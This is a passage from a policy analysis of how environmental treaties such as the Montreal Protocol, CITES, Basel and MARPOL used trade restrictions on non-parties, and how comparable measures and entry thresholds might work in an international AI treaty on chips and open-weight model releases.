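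In December 1995, the parties restricted Russia's exports of controlled substances, over its objections, and recommended funding to help it comply. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund. It was supposed to be a donor and owed the Fund more than $54 million, though it protested that it had become poorer than many of the countries it was meant to help. The money would instead come from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. Victor explains that the Facility would support a country only if the Implementation Committee approved its plan for complying.

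The threat of losing money could work quickly, at least in getting countries to report data, which is much easier than closing a chemical plant. When the parties threatened to withhold support from Mauritania, which had failed to report its data, they got almost immediate results. The committee had less success when it could only ask questions. It invited 16 countries that had persistently failed to report data to explain themselves, and four did not cooperate. Half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before.

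Stronger penalties were available in principle, but some governments were reluctant to adopt them. According to Victor, these governments were unsure they could meet the protocol's demanding limits and did not want to create a tougher procedure that might later apply to them.

Smuggling was another problem that the non-party rules could not solve. Developing countries could legally obtain new CFCs for 14 years after developed countries had to stop using them, which gave smugglers an opportunity. Lundberg and colleagues cite earlier research on corruption and the black market that emerged. Import and export licences help customs officers recognize illegal shipments, but the officers must also be willing to stop them.

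A more serious violation came to light in 2018, when scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, whose production the protocol had banned worldwide since 2010. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, linked it to illegal production and use there. China had been a party since 1991, so the bans on trade with non-parties did not apply to it. China took some targeted action against the violations, but the group argued that CFCs needed closer oversight worldwide.

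## What happened when other treaties restricted trade or set entry thresholds?

The ozone trade bans began alongside cheaper substitutes and new aid, so their effect is hard to isolate. Governments have also restricted trade, or delayed a treaty's start until enough countries joined, to protect seals, wildlife, tuna, the sea and the climate. Responses have ranged from quick compliance by the target to decades of indifference.

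### Fur seals: an import ban with shared profits

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the year at sea. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *The Northern Fur Seal*, hunters took almost a million skins in open water from 1879 to 1909, and lost many other seals that they shot or speared. Females made up 60–80% of the catch, which was disastrous for the Alaskan herd. The first full census, in 1912, counted only about 216,000 seals.

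In 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to stop hunting seals at sea. Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, they also closed their ports to anyone who hunted this way, and banned imports of skins from the protected herds unless a government had certified that hunters took them legally on the breeding islands. Ships from non-member countries could still kill seals on the high seas, but they couldn't resupply in the members' ports or sell to their furriers. Britain's membership also closed the London fur market, whose prices the convention used to value the skins.

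The convention compensated countries for giving up hunting at sea. The United States and Russia each gave Canada and Japan 15% of the skins from their islands, and Japan gave each of the other three 10% of its own. If the United States took 10,000 skins, it gave Canada and Japan 1,500 each and kept 7,000. In poor years it still owed each of them at least 1,000 skins, or $10,000 if it stopped the hunt, unless the herd fell below 100,000.

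Payments alone might have encouraged other countries to start sealing in the hope of being paid to stop. The import ban made starting a poor investment. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* lists five ingredients of the treaty's success: banning hunting at sea, sharing the catch, enforcing participation, enforcing compliance, and deterring new entrants.

The Alaskan herd grew to about 1.5 million in roughly 40 years, according to NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961). Better management of the hunt on land also helped. As war approached, Japan gave notice of withdrawal in October 1940, according to UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia*, and the treaty ended a year later.

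### CITES: trade only with the right papers

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which took effect in 1975, requires permits for trade in listed animals and plants. Its rule on non-parties is much milder than the Montreal Protocol's ban, because parties may still trade with a non-party that issues documents comparable to CITES permits.

*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (De Anzizu, 2023) describes how wildlife traders used countries outside CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, to make illegal goods look legal. The parties responded by tightening the conditions for trade with non-parties. Under CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)*, a non-party's permit should name the species and its origin, and certify that a scientific institution found the export would not harm the species' survival. Parties should also check that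 the non-party has recently given the CITES secretariat the details of its permit office and scientific institution. They should allow trade with non-parties in wild specimens of the most endangered species only in special cases.

In 1986, the United States stopped all wildlife imports from Singapore, which was outside the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Imposes Wildlife Ban on Singapore*, American officials had spent more than a year asking for proof of where the animals came from. Shipments of hides from the pangolin, a rare scaly mammal, finally prompted the ban. A World Wildlife Fund expert argued that such a small, urbanized island could not have enough wild animals to supply its exports.

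The ban covered trade worth about $17 million a year, including $12 million in tropical fish bred in Singapore. An embassy official said the fish were the main concern and that Singapore had pledged to join CITES. Singapore became a party that November, according to NParks' *About CITES*. An Associated Press report in the Phnom Penh Post also attributes the decision to American pressure.

This is unusually clear evidence that a trade threat led a non-party to join a treaty. But the United States went well beyond the treaty's rule on documents to get this result. It blocked legal trade to stop illegal trade, and Singapore's fish breeders stood to lose far more than its government could gain by protecting smugglers. Joining also didn't end the rhino horn trade at once. Singapore banned imports and exports in 1986 but let owners keep selling existing stocks domestically for years.

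### Basel: a ban with a way around it

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international shipments of hazardous and certain other wastes. Parties may not export these wastes to a non-party or import them from one. A non-party can therefore lose places to send its waste, as well as waste that its recycling firms want to buy.

The United States is the most important country outside the Basel Convention. It signed the convention in 1990, and the Senate approved ratification in 1992, but Congress has never passed the laws needed to carry it out. American companies have still kept trading waste with many parties, because Article 11 allows separate agreements with non-parties. The United States has such arrangements with Canada and Mexico, and with other rich countries through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

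These agreements must protect the environment as well as the convention does. De Anzizu considers it a weakness that the Basel secretariat has no power to check this comparable to the CITES secretariat's. The Montreal Protocol's exemption was harder to get because the parties decided together whether an outsider deserved it. Under Basel, an outsider needs only a few willing partners. If those partners can take most of the waste it wants to export, it loses little when the rest of the world is closed to it.

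The ban also puts little pressure on a country that has plenty of landfill space and its own treatment plants. It may have kept some American waste out of poorer countries, particularly since 2021, when the parties extended the controls to most mixed plastic waste. But the United States has not ratified the treaty, even after more than 30 years of the ban.

### Tuna: bans on named flag states

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its members. In the 1990s, ships registered in non-member countries were catching bluefin tuna while members' fleets had to cut back. A 1998 EU regulation (EUR-Lex) states that members could not manage the stock effectively unless non-members cooperated.

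Under the action plan of ICCAT (1994), members would first ask non-members to cooperate, then review what they had done by the end of 1995 and name those that had not changed their conduct. The commission would then recommend restrictions on bluefin imports from those countries.

Belize, Honduras and Panama were the first targets. The commission recommended bans on bluefin from Belize, which did not answer its requests, and Honduras, which replied but took no action (ICCAT, 1996). In a separate decision, it gave Panama until 1 January 1998 to show that it had changed (ICCAT, 1996). The evidence against Panama included trade documents showing large exports of bluefin to Japan.

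The ban on Panama's bluefin took effect on schedule (ICCAT 1999), but Panama joined the commission in 1998, and members later reopened their markets to its bluefin. Honduras joined in 2001 and Belize in 2005. Before joining, both faced wider bans, including one on swordfish dating from 1999 (ICCAT 2001). These countries did little when ICCAT merely asked, and acted only after they had lost access to members' markets or were about to.

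Fishing was harder to change than ICCAT's membership. A country that lets foreign owners register ships under its flag earns fees from them, and an owner can switch to another flag when one becomes a liability. By November 2000, ICCAT was banning imports of bigeye tuna from Belize, Cambodia, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. Scoop's *Atlantic Tuna Commission Wins Major Battle Against Pirate Fishing* (2000), a campaign group's press release, counted about 280 industrial vessels under those five flags. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final Rule to Implement Trade Restrictive Measures* (2004) shows that the United States was still adjusting its bans on individual countries four years later. ICCAT also began listing individual vessels, which made changing flags less useful.

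Japan's participation was crucial because it was the main high-priced market for these fish. If the Japanese market had stayed open, the ships would have lost few sales to the other members' bans. ICCAT now treats trade restrictions as a last resort.

### MARPOL: standards for anyone who wants to use a port

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for balance and then discharge the oily mixture at sea. A 1954 treaty limited these discharges, but inspectors could rarely catch a ship breaking the limits. The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), adopted in 1973 and revised in 1978, also required many new tankers to have separate tanks for the seawater, which inspectors can check for in port.

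Parties to the treaty must apply its rules to non-parties' ships as strictly as necessary to avoid favouring them, and can turn away or detain ships that fall short, whatever flag they fly. Shipowners from a country that hasn't joined must therefore still meet the standards if they want to trade with the parties.

A standard can spread once enough markets require it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tanker can earn 1 from each of ten markets, and separate tanks add 3 to its cost. If two markets require the tanks, the owner earns 7 by installing them and 8 by building a cheaper ship and giving up those markets. If four require them, the cheaper ship earns only 6, so the owner installs the tanks. Once a country's shipowners have bought compliant ships, its government gives up little by ratifying.

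MARPOL's main oil rules now cover nearly all the world's merchant tonnage. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that tanker owners complied much better with the equipment rules than with the limits on discharges. Builders, insurers and the societies that certify ships helped because they could check a ship's tanks before it sailed.

A country with a very large market could also set the standard by controlling access to it. The United States required double hulls on new tankers using its ports from 1990, and the MARPOL parties adopted a similar rule in 1992.

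### Entry thresholds without a penalty

To enter into force, MARPOL needed ratification by at least 15 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage between them. The tonnage requirement prevented a group of countries with few ships from bringing it into force, but it also caused a long delay. By 1976, only three countries had ratified the 1973 text, with under 1% of world tonnage between them. Governments found its rules on chemical cargoes too hard to meet, so the 1978 revision let them postpone those rules. The treaty took effect in 1983.

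Two climate treaties also combined a number of states with a share of the problem, but neither restricted trade with outsiders.

| Treaty | States needed | Share needed | Adopted | In force | Consequence of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL | 15 | 50% of merchant tonnage | 1973 | 1983 | Ships must still meet the standards in parties' ports |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | Two-thirds of consumption | 1987 | 1989 | Loss of trade in controlled chemicals |
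| Kyoto Protocol | 55 | 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 CO₂ emissions | 1997 | 2005 | None under the treaty |
| Paris Agreement | 55 | 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 2015 | 2016 | None under the treaty |

The Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialized countries, could take effect only if countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. The United States, which accounted for 36.1%, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Without Russia's 17.4%, the remaining countries had only 46.5%, so Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. It ratified in November 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

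Once Kyoto's entry threshold was met, the United States could still benefit from other countries' cuts without making any under the treaty, and it faced no penalty for doing so. Canada ratified, missed its target and withdrew. Before any of this, Barrett had warned that Kyoto's negotiators were preoccupied with targets and timetables and had neglected enforcement and participation.

The Paris Agreement met its entry threshold within a year, mainly because joining required little. Each country chooses its own target, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement did not restrict its trade either time. Governments can use a threshold to know when enough others have joined, but a threshold by itself gives the remaining governments no reason to join.

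### The EU's carbon border levy

The European Union has since added its own trade measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which applies to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Companies had to report emissions starting in October 2023, and imports have incurred a charge since January 2026.

The levy is meant to match what European producers pay for their emissions. The importer adds up the emissions from making the goods, subtracts an allowance for the free permits European producers still receive, and buys certificates for the rest at the price of EU permits. The importer can also deduct any carbon price the foreign producer has paid at home.

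Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel, each of which caused 2 tonnes of emissions, and certificates cost €80 per tonne of emissions. If European producers qualify for free permits covering 1.4 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, the 2026 adjustment exempts 97.5% of that amount, or 1,365 tonnes of emissions for the whole shipment. The importer pays €50,800 for the other 635 tonnes. The free permits end in 2034, when the importer would pay €160,000 in certificates for the same shipment. If the producer had by then paid its own government €30 per tonne of emissions, or €60,000, the importer would owe €100,000.

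The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to introduce carbon prices, since they can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. But a national carbon price raises the cost of goods sold at home too. A country that sends only 5% of its steel to Europe may prefer to pay the levy on that 5%. Its companies could also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting their total emissions.

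Several exporting countries have moved toward carbon pricing. Brazil passed a law to create a carbon market in 2024, and Türkiye did the same in 2025, when China also extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium. All three had other reasons to act, so the EU's carbon border levy can explain only part of this shift. Other countries have resisted the levy: Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, India has repeatedly objected, and the United States obtained a promise of more flexibility in a 2025 trade deal.

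These are mostly reactions to an expected cost. Certificates go on sale only in February 2027, and importers have until September 2027 to settle their bills for 2026. Free permits also keep the first year's charges small, so it is too early to say whether the levy reduces emissions abroad. The levy was designed mainly to prevent leakage, and countries don't have to join anything to avoid it.

### The argument over plastics

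Negotiators of a treaty to end plastic pollution have debated since at least 2023 whether to include trade measures against non-parties. The EU, Norway, Ecuador, Georgia, Monaco and the Cook Islands proposed them before the second round of talks, according to de Anzizu. The Plastics Treaty Legal Advisory Service's *Non-Party Provisions* (2023) compares the planned treaty to agreements that restrict specific substances, a comparison that suggests the Montreal Protocol as a model.

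A November 2024 review of the draft text found options that ranged from banning exports of non-compliant materials to only cooperating on sustainable trade. *A Global Framework for Reducing Greenhouse Gases Arising from Plastics* (Pumberger, Gupta and Camiña, 2024) also describes an industry much larger than the one that made CFCs. About 300 producers run 1,200 plants that make the raw material for single-use plastics. China has 35% of the world's capacity to produce plastic polymers, and poorer countries are mostly net importers.

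If the largest producers stayed out of a plastics treaty, a trade ban could deprive them of customers, but it would also deprive many parties of cheap supplies. The parties would then have to find other suppliers among themselves or use less plastic. The campaign group GAIA is more optimistic. Its *A Strong Plastics Treaty Will Help Solve Plastic Pollution* argues that willing countries could go ahead and use access to their markets to influence the rest, because many companies would rather change their products everywhere than make different versions.

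The likely targets of such a ban are also negotiating the treaty. IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, reports that a small group including Iran, India and Russia helped keep trade measures out of the draft released in December 2024. Opponents argue that other treaties already cover hazardous chemicals and waste, and that trade rules belong at the World Trade Organization. Because the talks have proceeded by consensus, a few governments can block a clause aimed at them.

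The August 2025 session in Geneva ended without a plastics treaty. In January 2026, IUCN's *Gaps and synergies between proposals for a Global Plastics Treaty* was still comparing proposals. Many governments support the clause, but there is no agreed text.

### What the successful cases have in common

Trade limits clearly changed outsiders' behaviour in the cases of Singapore, Panama and the tanker owners, and probably discouraged new sealers. These cases share four features, but they are too few and too varied to prove that all four are necessary.

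Outsiders differed in how much they needed what treaty members withheld. Singapore's breeders needed American buyers for their fish, and tankers cannot operate without ports. The United States, however, could manage without most of the waste trade that the Basel Convention denied it.

**Tuna and sealskin sellers had few other markets.** Japan dominated the market for expensive tuna, and the fur seal convention closed London as well as the other members' markets. Steelmakers can more easily avoid the EU's levy by selling elsewhere.

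**Officials could identify the goods at a border.** Certified sealskins carried an official mark, and inspectors can see a tanker's tanks. Where officials depended on papers, as with wildlife and tuna, traders looked for countries that would issue papers that suited them. The parties then had to keep checking both the goods and the countries that issued the papers.

**The target could end the restriction by changing its conduct.** Panama could join and control its fleet, and a shipowner could install the required tanks. But a remedy that is easy for the target can achieve too little for the members. Under the Basel Convention, the United States regained much of its trade through separate agreements without having to join.

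## What would an equivalent AI treaty contain, and who would have to join?

Researchers have drafted several AI agreements that would restrict trade with countries that do not join, but governments have not begun to negotiate one. The drafts differ in what they restrict and in how a non-member could get the restrictions lifted. None was written mainly to stop open-weight releases.

### Certifying countries

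*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need AI laws that met an agreed minimum standard and regulators able to enforce them. The plan leaves out military and intelligence systems.

Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country. They could also withhold AI chips, models and other AI products from that country. A country with little AI industry could join cheaply, because the organization would offer to inspect companies on its behalf.

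In the basic version, each government would decide whether to adopt these restrictions. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, adopting them could become a condition of certification. A government that kept trading freely with an outsider would then risk losing its own certification. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol dealt with the same free-rider problem by requiring every party to impose the bans. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version would be harder to launch, and that if a few large markets left, they could set off a cascade of exits. In the earlier game, this would mean that membership had fallen below the tipping point.

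The minimum standard could require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations, companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could lose its licence for renting chips to an unlicensed company.

The plan does not ban open-weight release outright, but a developer could hardly meet its licensing conditions after publishing a model's weights. Regulators would control access to licensed models and could require developers to prevent unauthorized copying of the weights and some kinds of retraining. A company's licence would also depend on following guidance about sharing models. The details of these conditions would depend on whoever wrote the standards.

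Trager and colleagues would let a small group of countries start and add others over time. Hagen and Schneider's work on climate clubs suggests this is risky, because a small club that restricts trade can fall apart when outsiders retaliate.

### Reserving chips for members

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, with a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and fear that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty, and either country could veto a decision.

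Members would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip, first sold in 2022) in declared facilities that inspectors could visit. The trade rules depend on the item and on whether the buyer is a party:

| Item | Supply to a party | Supply to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, with tracking | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Normally refused |
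| Other advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Unrestricted | Only with authorization and tracking |
| Rented computing power | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed, with monitoring; a ban is optional |
| Hosted models | Allowed | Allowed; a ban is optional |

The rules are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. Under looser rules, a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

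Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a positive incentive to join. In that respect the chip ban is a conditional restriction, since a country can end it by becoming a party. But the ban is also a form of denial, because it is meant to keep chips from any country that might use them to build superintelligence. If denial failed, parties could escalate to sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force, whereas the Montreal Protocol had no comparable escalation.

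The draft deals with open weights mostly by preventing developers from training more powerful models. Its commentary concedes that nobody can feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. The draft would instead prohibit anyone from retraining an existing model with more than 10^23 operations and ban the publication of some research into better training methods.

Critics could object that the plan requires far too much surveillance and gives up most of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept that it has serious drawbacks and that governments lack the political will to adopt it. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more than the surveillance would. They justify the plan's drawbacks by the risk of extinction, so a government worried mainly about criminals misusing published models would probably find the terms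 excessive.

### A club of allies

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe AI widely and work together to stop non-members from undermining those two commitments. Control over chips would give members leverage over non-members. The commitments don't address open weights separately, so members would have to decide whether their safety rules limited the publication of model weights.

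Allies may find it easier to agree with each other than with China, but a club without China would leave out the country that produces most of the best open-weight models. China also objects to such clubs. When ten governments signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

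In January 2025, the Biden administration published a unilateral rule on exports of AI chips and on where companies could store the weights of advanced models. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, the rule divided the world's countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before it was due to take effect. The rule gave an AI holdout no particular reason to refrain from releasing a model, because it exempted weights that a developer had already published and grouped countries largely by their relationship with the United States.

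### Matching Article 4 to AI

A treaty on open-weight release could borrow more directly from the Montreal Protocol. The table pairs the main parts of Article 4 with possible AI equivalents. A "restricted model" is one that the treaty would bar developers from publishing.

| Montreal Protocol | Possible AI treaty |
|---|---|
| No imports of the chemicals from non-parties | No purchases of AI chips or AI services from non-parties |
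| No exports of the chemicals to non-parties | No supply of AI chips, hosted models or rented computing power to non-parties |
| No imports of products containing the chemicals | No imports of phones, cars or software with a restricted model inside |
| Possible ban on products made with the chemicals | Possible ban on goods designed or made with a restricted model |
| Parties discourage exports of production technology | Parties discourage or ban exports of chipmaking equipment |
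| No new subsidies for exports of plants and equipment | No public finance for chip factories or large data centres in non-parties |
| Exception for technology that recycles or replaces the chemicals | Exception for safety tests and security tools |
| Exemption for non-parties that comply | Exemption for non-parties that accept inspection and prevent restricted releases |
| Separate non-party status for each chemical | Separate non-party status for each kind of dangerous model |

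Like CFCs, AI chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, and Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognize today's chips by features such as their large amount of fast memory. But CFCs were themselves the pollutant, so the parties' bans reduced the damage as well as putting pressure on non-parties, whereas most uses of AI chips are harmless. Withholding chips from a holdout may slow the training of its next model, but it can't stop the holdout from publishing one it has already trained.

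Article 4 was written for goods, so an AI treaty would need new rules for services. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, a non-party that rented 1,600 of them in a party's data centre could do it in about a week. A treaty that banned only chip exports would still allow this. The United States has faced the same problem with its own export controls. In November 2026, it tightened restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

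Threatening to withhold services has one advantage over threatening to withhold goods, because a company that rents out chips or hosts a model can cut off a customer at any time, while a company that has delivered a drum of CFCs can't easily get it back.

### Where the match fails

The Montreal Protocol's formula for consumption subtracts exports, which works because a tonne of CFCs sold abroad is no longer available at home. But a developer that sends a copy of a model abroad still has the model. If we count one model produced and one copy exported, the formula gives the developer's country zero consumption, even though its companies can still use the model as much as before. An AI treaty would therefore need a rule about which models developers may publish, rather than staged cuts in use of 20% and then 50%.

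Import bans also work differently when the product is free. A CFC producer lost money when it lost foreign buyers, but a developer that gives away its model weights has no download revenue to lose. It may earn money from a hosted version of the same model, and the treaty's parties could block access to that version. Stopping their own citizens from downloading the weights would be much harder.

The rule on products "made with" a restricted model would probably be the hardest to enforce. If a drug company used a holdout's model to help choose a molecule, the finished pills would contain no trace of the model. The Montreal parties never banned circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, which posed the same difficulty for customs officers. Yet the main import rule in Trager and colleagues' plan is close to such a ban, since it would cover any goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains. They recognize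 that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their rule would be more practical if it began with hosted AI services and with products that run a model, which inspectors can test.

An exemption for compliant non-parties looks more promising, and might be essential because of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but which most governments do not recognize as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but says it follows the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could include a similar arrangement.

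Compliance would be harder to prove than it was for Colombia, which could send the Montreal parties figures for its past use of CFCs. A country can show that its developers have not published a restricted model, but the parties also need to know that they won't publish one next month. An exempt country would probably need a law requiring approval before release, as well as inspections of its large data centres. The Montreal parties could have withdrawn an exemption after limited damage if a country went back to CFCs, but withdrawing one after an open-weight release would not bring the weights back.

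### Choosing a participation threshold

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. The negotiators of an AI treaty would have to choose what to measure instead of consumption, and their choice could determine whether China or the United States was able to block the treaty by not ratifying it.

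| Rule for entry into force | Possible without China? | Possible without the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven ratifications | Yes | Yes |
| Two-thirds of advanced chip production | Yes, if Taiwan counts | Yes, if Taiwan counts |
| Two-thirds of installed AI computing power | Yes | No |
| More than two-thirds of leading developers | No | No |

Counting states would be simple, but it would be a poor measure of how much AI a treaty covered. The November 2026 declaration had ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow. If those thirteen countries signed a treaty, they could meet a threshold of eleven without China, but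 so could eleven countries with no large data centres or leading AI developers.

**Counting chip production** would make Taiwan decisive. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. If all of that production counted as Taiwan's, Taiwan could satisfy a two-thirds rule alone. If Taiwan could not join and its promise to comply did not count, all other countries together would have only about 10%. Taiwan's share would be smaller if the treaty counted production by factory location, since TSMC makes some of its chips in the United States.

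A production test would also overlook countries that control one essential step. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands makes few advanced AI chips, so it would add almost nothing to the parties' share of production. But if it joined, the parties could cut off new supplies of a machine that a holdout's chip factories may need. They might get more leverage from controlling all of one step than from making two-thirds of the final product.

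Counting installed computing power comes closest to the Montreal rule, because it measures where the chips are used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world total, and companies have built many data centres since. On those figures, the United States alone could meet a two-thirds threshold, while all other countries together would reach only about 25%.

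China would get a veto only if the threshold were above 85%. A threshold of 86% would require both countries, which together have 90%. But if China's true share were 13%, the rest of the world would have 87% and could meet that threshold without it. Governments would also have to agree on which country's share includes a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents.

**Counting developers** relates more closely to the danger, since only a developer able to train a restricted model can publish one. Scher and colleagues estimate the number of leading AI researchers from the staff lists of six developers: OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen and Kimi in China. If a treaty required states with more than two-thirds of these developers to join, both countries would have to, since the threshold would be five of the six. Adding Anthropic and xAI would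 give the United States five of eight, or 62.5%, which is still below the threshold.

Small changes to the list could determine whether the threshold was met. If negotiators added the French developer Mistral, the United States and France would have six of the nine developers. They would meet a rule of "at least two-thirds" without China, but not one of "more than two-thirds". Governments would argue over which companies belonged on the list, and it would need updating as new ones caught up.

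No share below 100% fits the problem well, because a single developer's release can defeat the limit. The treaty could instead name every country with a capable developer and require them all to ratify. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology. It has still not entered into force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A list of two or three countries would be easier to satisfy. Negotiators could also set a separate, higher threshold for the trade measures, as the Kigali Amendment did.

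### What each absence would cost

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years. By this estimate, China's absence would shorten the delay by about three-quarters.

These figures concern the development of the most capable models, not their publication, and a Chinese company might catch up but keep its weights private. But the UK estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capabilities is similar, so a limit that Chinese developers ignored might keep a new capability out of public hands for only about half a year.

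If the United States stayed out, the treaty might not cause any delay, because American developers already have the most advanced models and could publish them. The parties would also have much less to withhold, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle refuse to supply the United States, but all three rely on it for their security, so the threat would not be believable.

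Scher and colleagues conclude that both countries must join, and they expect nearly every other country to follow. This is plausible because many countries depend on one or both of them for trade or security, but it is a judgement about the two countries' influence rather than a result from a model or experiment.

### Would world trade law allow it?

A treaty's parties can agree to limit trade with each other, but they can't waive the rights of a country that stays outside. Nearly all the likely parties and holdouts belong to the World Trade Organization. Under its General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members generally may not ban imports or exports of goods, and must give each other equally favourable treatment. A ban on selling chips to non-parties would conflict with both rules, so its supporters would need an exception.

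Article XX of GATT lets governments restrict trade for certain aims, such as when this is necessary to protect human life or health, or when it relates to conserving "exhaustible natural resources". The ozone bans had a good claim to both exceptions. An AI treaty would have to rely mainly on the one for life and health, perhaps by pointing to models that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Its supporters would need evidence of that danger, and would have to explain why a ban on chips was necessary and why a measure less damaging to trade wouldn't be enough.

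Even when a measure has an acceptable aim, governments may not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised trade restriction.

A dispute over shrimp shows how this test works. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same turtle rules as its own, and had negotiated seriously with some but not others. It then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective and tried harder to negotiate. In 2001, the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

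An AI treaty would therefore be easier to defend if it judged countries by their conduct. Suppose two non-parties both license advanced models, admit inspectors and prevent restricted releases. Banning trade with only one of them would be hard to justify, and so would banning trade with both if the parties did nothing more themselves. Exempting compliant non-parties would solve much of this problem. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would meet this standard fairly well because it assesses each country's laws and enforcement. A rule that normally refuses chips to every non-party would be harder to defend.

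GATT's Article XXI lets a government take action it considers necessary to protect its "essential security interests", but only in certain circumstances, such as trade that supplies a military, or a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government may judge for itself whether it qualifies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel accepted Russia's use of the exception to restrict transit from Ukraine, but only after checking that an emergency existed. In 2022, another panel rejected the American argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

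Cutting off AI services may face fewer legal obstacles than cutting off chips. The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services mostly protects foreign companies that want to sell to a member's customers. A non-party's developers could claim that protection through their government if the parties blocked their hosted models. The agreement would seem to offer much less to customers in the non-party if the parties stopped their own companies from serving them. It also has exceptions for public order, health and security.

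Governments can also ask the WTO for permission in advance. In 2003, its members granted a waiver for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups off the market. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants. But the WTO normally decides on waivers by consensus, so a powerful AI holdout could block a similar one.

No government has ever brought a GATT or WTO case against the trade bans in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol's negotiators had consulted a legal expert from the GATT secretariat, who thought Article XX could cover the bans. More importantly, the number of possible complainants kept shrinking as countries joined, and a non-party that met the limits could get an exemption instead of suing. Governments tolerated the bans, but no tribunal has confirmed that they were legal.

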